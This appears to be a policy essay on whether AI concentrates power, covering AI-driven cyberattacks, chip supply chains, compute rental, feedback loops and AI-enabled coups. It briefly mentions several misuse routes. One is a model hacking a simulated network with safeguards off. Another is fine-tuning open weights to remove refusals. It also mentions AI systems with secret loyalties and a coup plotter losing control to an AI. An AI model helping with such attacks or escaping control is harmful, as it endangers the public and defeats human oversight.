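Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, software and AI research, so applying it to war is largely inference. Cyberattack is the military use most like these fields, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Some serious cyber tasks already cost little. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, though with its safeguards off, no defenders and an accidental head start. The quickest attempt cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

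If one agent can reliably break into a network, extra copies mainly let an attacker target more networks at once. Extra copies matter more for finding well-hidden flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that a model has a 5% chance each of finding on any attempt, and another 20 for which the chance is 0.1%. A defender who makes 100 attempts will find almost all of the first group and about two of the second. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find all 40, including about 18 that the defender missed.

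Small defenders could reduce this disadvantage by sharing the flaws they find, since one fix can protect everyone who uses the same program. But someone still has to test and install the fix, and the operator of a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, a delay that more agents would do little to shorten.

In intelligence analysis, a hundred times as many agents could read a hundred times as many intercepted messages or satellite images, until no unread material remained. An army would then need more sensors to collect more. It would also need people to check the results. Suppose that 10,000 images include ten of hidden missile launchers, and that the agents find all ten but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Human analysts would have to sort the ten real launchers from about 100 false alarms. With a million similar images, they would have to check about 11,000 flagged images.

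Some military planning is easy to check, such as the railway timetables Prussia's general staff drew up. A small state might now have AI agents do much of this work at a modest price, which would lower the minimum efficient size for good staff work. More copies of the model would help less in predicting what an enemy will do, because a thousand simulated campaigns can all rest on the same mistaken assumption about whether the enemy will fight.

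How much additional copies speed up weapons design depends on how well computer simulations can replace physical tests. Suppose a new missile takes 12 months to design and 24 to test and put into production. Even if AI agents finished the design instantly, the project would take only a third less time. A large state might still gain by exploring many more designs, but it would need test ranges to compare them and, as Ukraine found with its jet-powered drone, factories to build the best one.

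Human decisions may limit all of these uses. If an agent finds a target in a minute and an officer takes an hour to approve the strike, making the search a hundred times faster saves less than a minute. More officers could approve more targets, but each decision would still take an hour. A government could let the agents act without approval, but that would remove the last human check on their work, which they might not have checked themselves.

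## How AI models differ from earlier weapons

A government that lets AI agents act without an officer's approval no longer needs the officer, whereas siege guns and battleships always needed crews, who sometimes disobeyed. In 1910, for example, Brazilian sailors threatened their own capital with their dreadnoughts' guns. AI models also differ from earlier weapons in how people copy them, pay for them and obtain the hardware to run them, and some of these differences help small actors.

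### Exact copies that fighting does not use up

An AI model differs from earlier weapons because much of the skill is in its parameters. Anyone who downloads a model that can write and debug software gets that ability with the file. A drawing of a gun, by contrast, was of little use without the founder who made the gun, and he took his skill with him when he moved abroad. Similarly, Brazil could buy excellent battleships but not the ability to maintain them.

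Exact copying also makes theft more rewarding. A spy who stole the plans for a stealth fighter would still need experienced teams to build the aircraft, while a thief who copied a closed model's weights could run the model the same day, given enough chips.

Exact copying also lets large actors deploy more AI models without a loss of quality. An army that grows quickly tends to get worse because it runs short of experienced officers and has to accept weaker recruits, but the hundred-thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. However, the copies have the same flaws, so an enemy who finds an input that misleads one can try it on all the others. If the weights are public, the enemy can search for such inputs on its own computers without anyone noticing.

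Fighting does not use up the copies either. If 1,000 agents attack a computer network that 100 agents defend, neither side has to shrink, whereas both would in Lanchester's equations. The defenders remain outnumbered ten to one, but the attackers cannot wipe them out. On the other hand, insurgents could not wear down public support for a war by destroying agents, because people would not mourn agents that an operator can restart in seconds.

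A contest between AI agents depends on how many working chips each side has, whereas Russia and Ukraine have to replace millions of drones a year. Chips last for years and, unlike a dreadnought, can serve paying customers in peacetime. A country with large commercial data centres could turn them to military use at short notice. Its enemy would probably do better to attack the data centres than the agents. Large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity, while a small group can hide one server and keep a spare copy of the model on a disk.

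### Renting compute and losing it

The compute needed to run AI models can be rented by the hour. Early modern rulers could hire mercenaries, but navies could not rent battleships for a few days. The $504,000 that rents one server of eight B300 chips for a year would, at the same hourly price, rent 365 servers (2,920 chips) for a day. At nine agents per server, a small organization could run almost 3,300 agents for that day instead of nine all year.

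Renting chips suits an actor that needs a lot of computing power only occasionally, for example to check all its software after somebody discovers a new kind of attack. But many others would want to rent chips on the same day, so the price could rise sharply or the chips could run out.

The provider can also end the service at any moment. Britain could seize the Ottomans' two battleships in 1914 because it had not yet delivered them, and a cloud company always keeps control of the chips its customers rent. Rented compute is therefore least reliable when the customer quarrels with the government that has authority over the provider. Customers can reduce this risk by using providers in several countries and by owning a few chips for their most important work.

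### Few suppliers of chips

Saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, forms where dung and urine soak into soil, and English collectors dug it from stables and dovecotes. Iron ore is also common. A state that could not import these materials could often produce some at home, though perhaps at a high price.

Unlike many earlier weapons, advanced AI models depend on chips that only a few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, including Nvidia's, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells the most advanced type. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars. China makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, but those chips are less advanced.

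Taiwan and the Netherlands are small, so control over the supply of chips does not depend only on a country's size. But both rely on the United States for protection, and ASML's machines contain American technology. This has given the American government considerable influence over who can buy the machines and the chips.

Open-weight models do not remove this dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that they make people less reliant on a few rich technology companies. But Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many actors train and run models and none of them is strong enough to develop its own chips.

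An embargo on chips works more slowly than one on gunpowder, which an army burns as it fights. The target can keep using the chips it already has, but it falls further behind each year as others buy better ones.

### AI that helps build more AI

Unlike a cannon, a general-purpose AI model may be able to help develop and produce the expensive resources needed to use it, by writing software that runs it more efficiently, designing chips, or planning and eventually operating factories.

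In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine a feedback loop in which better AI produces still better AI. If AI improves only software, they expect power to concentrate in one country or company, because the leader can make progress using the chips it already has. If AI also improves the design and production of chips, they expect the gains to spread across many countries and industries. They suggest that China and the Gulf states might play a large part in this broader loop because they have strong industrial bases and more permissive regulation.

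80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how investment could drive the broader feedback loop. AI chip production is doubling roughly every year. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or more an hour, and investors would pay for many more chips. Profit per chip would probably fall as more chips competed for the same work, but the owners of the first chips would have earned the most by then.

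As with falling prices, growth leaves the ratio between large and small actors unchanged if both grow at the same rate. But if one actor starts with 100 times as much compute as another and doubles it every year, while the smaller one's compute grows by 50% a year, the ratio reaches about 421 to 1 after five years. The leader might grow faster by using an unreleased model to design the next one.

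Few actors could start such a loop. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities can hardly get the compute. It is also unclear how strong the loop would be. The models in Owen and Bye's test were poor at inventing training methods, but models are improving so fast that this may soon change.

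Conquest is the nearest historical parallel, since Prussia could use Silesia's taxes to pay for its next war. But Prussia's neighbours could see the conquest and form an alliance against Prussia. An AI developer's rivals may not notice its internal progress until much later.

### If governments no longer need people

Mass armies needed so many soldiers that some governments offered votes and welfare partly in return for service. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialization also gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage by bringing workers together in cities, where they could organize strikes, and by making states dependent on taxes from most of the population.

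Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they fear voters less or fear revolt more. Industrialization made elites fear voters less, because a car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate and factory owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from an educated workforce. Revolt became more dangerous when workers lived in cities and commoners served in the army.

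Garfinkel thinks automation could reverse most of these changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would have no effect if nobody needed workers or conscripts, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters. People who lived on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution, and dividing up investment income would disrupt production less than dividing up a factory. He thinks there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

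That estimate is rough. One reader objected that it depends on how often two-century trends have lasted, and suggested staying closer to even odds until someone has counted such trends. But Garfinkel's explanation does not depend on the number. Giving everyone an AI model would not answer his argument either, because a government with its own copies would not need citizens more if they had one too.

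Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons: people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. The first reason is weak in a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource, and would also be weak in a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out and a government funded by it still needs soldiers and officials.

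Drago and Laine's own evidence suggests that the effects of resource income depend a lot on politics. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

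Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones, so they think a country needs to be a democracy before AI replaces its workers. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong rejected its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the countries differ in too many other ways. The criticism is fair, but Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. The same reader found it implausible that AI would become capable of every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways.

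*Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on AI tokens before they lose their reasons to serve citizens. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services. Citizens of those two countries have little power to choose or remove their rulers, so their example shows that people without much political leverage can live comfortably for as long as the ruler allows it.

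Drago and Laine recommend spreading access to AI as widely as possible, through open models, cheap local hardware and tools that each user can adapt. They hope this will keep more people economically useful for longer. They oppose putting AI under a single national project because they do not trust whoever runs it to give up power later. But they accept that wide access also lets more people cause catastrophes, so they want better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They expect wide access to delay the problem rather than solve it permanently.

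### Coups without soldiers

Rulers and plotters also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later relies on. A small group could also have sole access to the most powerful AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson says in an ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that developers may be able to program AI workers for "complete obedience".

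The three researchers want AI companies to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that a legislature, for example, could check the executive with equally good tools. Such sharing would be much narrower than publishing the weights. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. Open weights would weaken that safeguard because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

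A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, since there may be nobody left to control it. That might discourage a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control to the AI after seizing power.

### How much leverage people would lose

Rulers who need people do not always bargain with them. The Janissaries were slaves, and French West African conscripts could not vote. Democracy also needed unions, parties and courts to turn the need for workers and soldiers into rights. Many of these institutions could outlast the conditions that produced them, as universal suffrage outlasted conscription. But governments that ended conscription still needed taxpayers and workers, so that example only shows what happens when people lose one source of leverage.

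Automation might also concentrate workers' leverage among fewer people before eliminating it. Suppose people do 5% of the work in an economy and AI does the rest. A strike by shop assistants would hardly matter to the government, but a strike by the technicians who keep power stations and data centres running could stop almost everything.

AI may also make voters more effective. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that American voters with more newspaper coverage knew more about their candidates and had harder-working legislators. It argues that AI could inform voters far better and make government more capable. But Boix writes in *AI and democracy* that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people. Voters may therefore gain most where they already have fair elections.

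In 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled human power grabs*, Davidson argues that industrial countries gained an advantage from having educated, free populations, and that AI could remove it. Competition between states might then put less pressure on them to treat people well. Poor countries might also lose bargaining power abroad. Boix expects companies to move production back to rich countries, which would hurt economies that now depend on cheap labour. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers whether human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, though he treats this as an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

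The argument about lost leverage is most convincing for autocracies, where citizens have few other ways to influence their rulers. In an established democracy, much depends on whether voters secure a share of the income from AI while the government still needs them.

### Ding on adoption and engineering skills

Owning the best models may matter less than it seems. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, mainly by adopting them throughout its economy. He argues that this requires many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

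Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes the American lead largely to the use of machine tools in one industry after another, supported by widespread training in mechanical engineering. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s, but did not overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely through its economy.

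If AI follows this pattern, a company or country with the best model will gain less than one that uses good models in its hospitals, factories and government offices. Open weights would make such broad use easier, and a small country with many engineers could do well. But using AI everywhere means running many copies, which requires a lot of compute.

Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install. AI agents may be able to rewrite an organization's software and adapt themselves to its work. If so, a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less, and a shortage of chips would matter more. Ding also mainly compares countries that were already large, so his theory better explains which great power takes the lead than whether a small state can keep up with one.

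### Parity or enough

France never had as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union because it needed only enough to deter an attack. A small actor may likewise meet some of its needs with much less AI than its rival has. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raises the question of what governments with hackers, armed forces and plenty of compute could do using open models only a year behind the best ones.

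Falling prices help actors with smaller budgets. If the cost of a given level of AI falls ninefold a year, an actor with a hundredth of its rival's budget can afford the rival's current level in about two years. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the actor needs the AI for.

| Purpose | What determines how much AI is enough | Would two-year-old AI do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting abuse, such as corrupt public contracts | The number of records and how well officials hide their actions | Often, if the law gives access to the records |
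| Refusing cooperation with a powerful provider or state | The needs of the actor's own essential services | Often, if the actor owns enough chips |
| Defending a computer network | The attacker's models and number of attempts | Often not |

Drago and Laine know of no general argument that more intelligence has either increasing or diminishing returns. They expect it to help most in races, such as those to make a discovery or trade first, and less where success depends on missing information or a physical process. A small actor that can stay out of such races is therefore much less likely to need parity.

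An actor with enough AI may still lack enough influence. A citizens' group could use AI to discover a corrupt contract but would still need a court to cancel it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can challenge decisions. Refusing to cooperate works only if the other side needs the cooperation. A small country could stop its programmers from working for a rival, but the rival would lose little if its AI agents could do the same work.

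### Which differences favour centralization

AI models can be copied exactly and run on rented compute, which makes them less like siege guns and battleships and favours small actors. The need for rare skills and very large purchases did much to keep small actors out, but an organization can now download the skills and rent the hardware for a day. A rival's larger number of copies also matters less when a task needs only a limited amount of AI. Another difference is that fighting does not use up copies of a model, which could help either small or large actors.

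The small number of chip suppliers strengthens the historical conclusion that widely available military technology can centralize power. AI models need costly chips, as navies needed costly shipyards, but fewer states can make chips than could build shipyards. AI that improves its own software and hardware could centralize power further if the leader keeps the improvements to itself.

The declining need for people could have the largest effect within states. Siege armies, railway mobilization and battle fleets gave rulers more power but also made them depend on soldiers, sailors and taxpayers, who could desert, mutiny or demand something in return. A government that relied on chips instead would depend on people much less. Chip supply is already concentrated, but this effect is still a forecast, since every government today relies on human soldiers, officials and workers.
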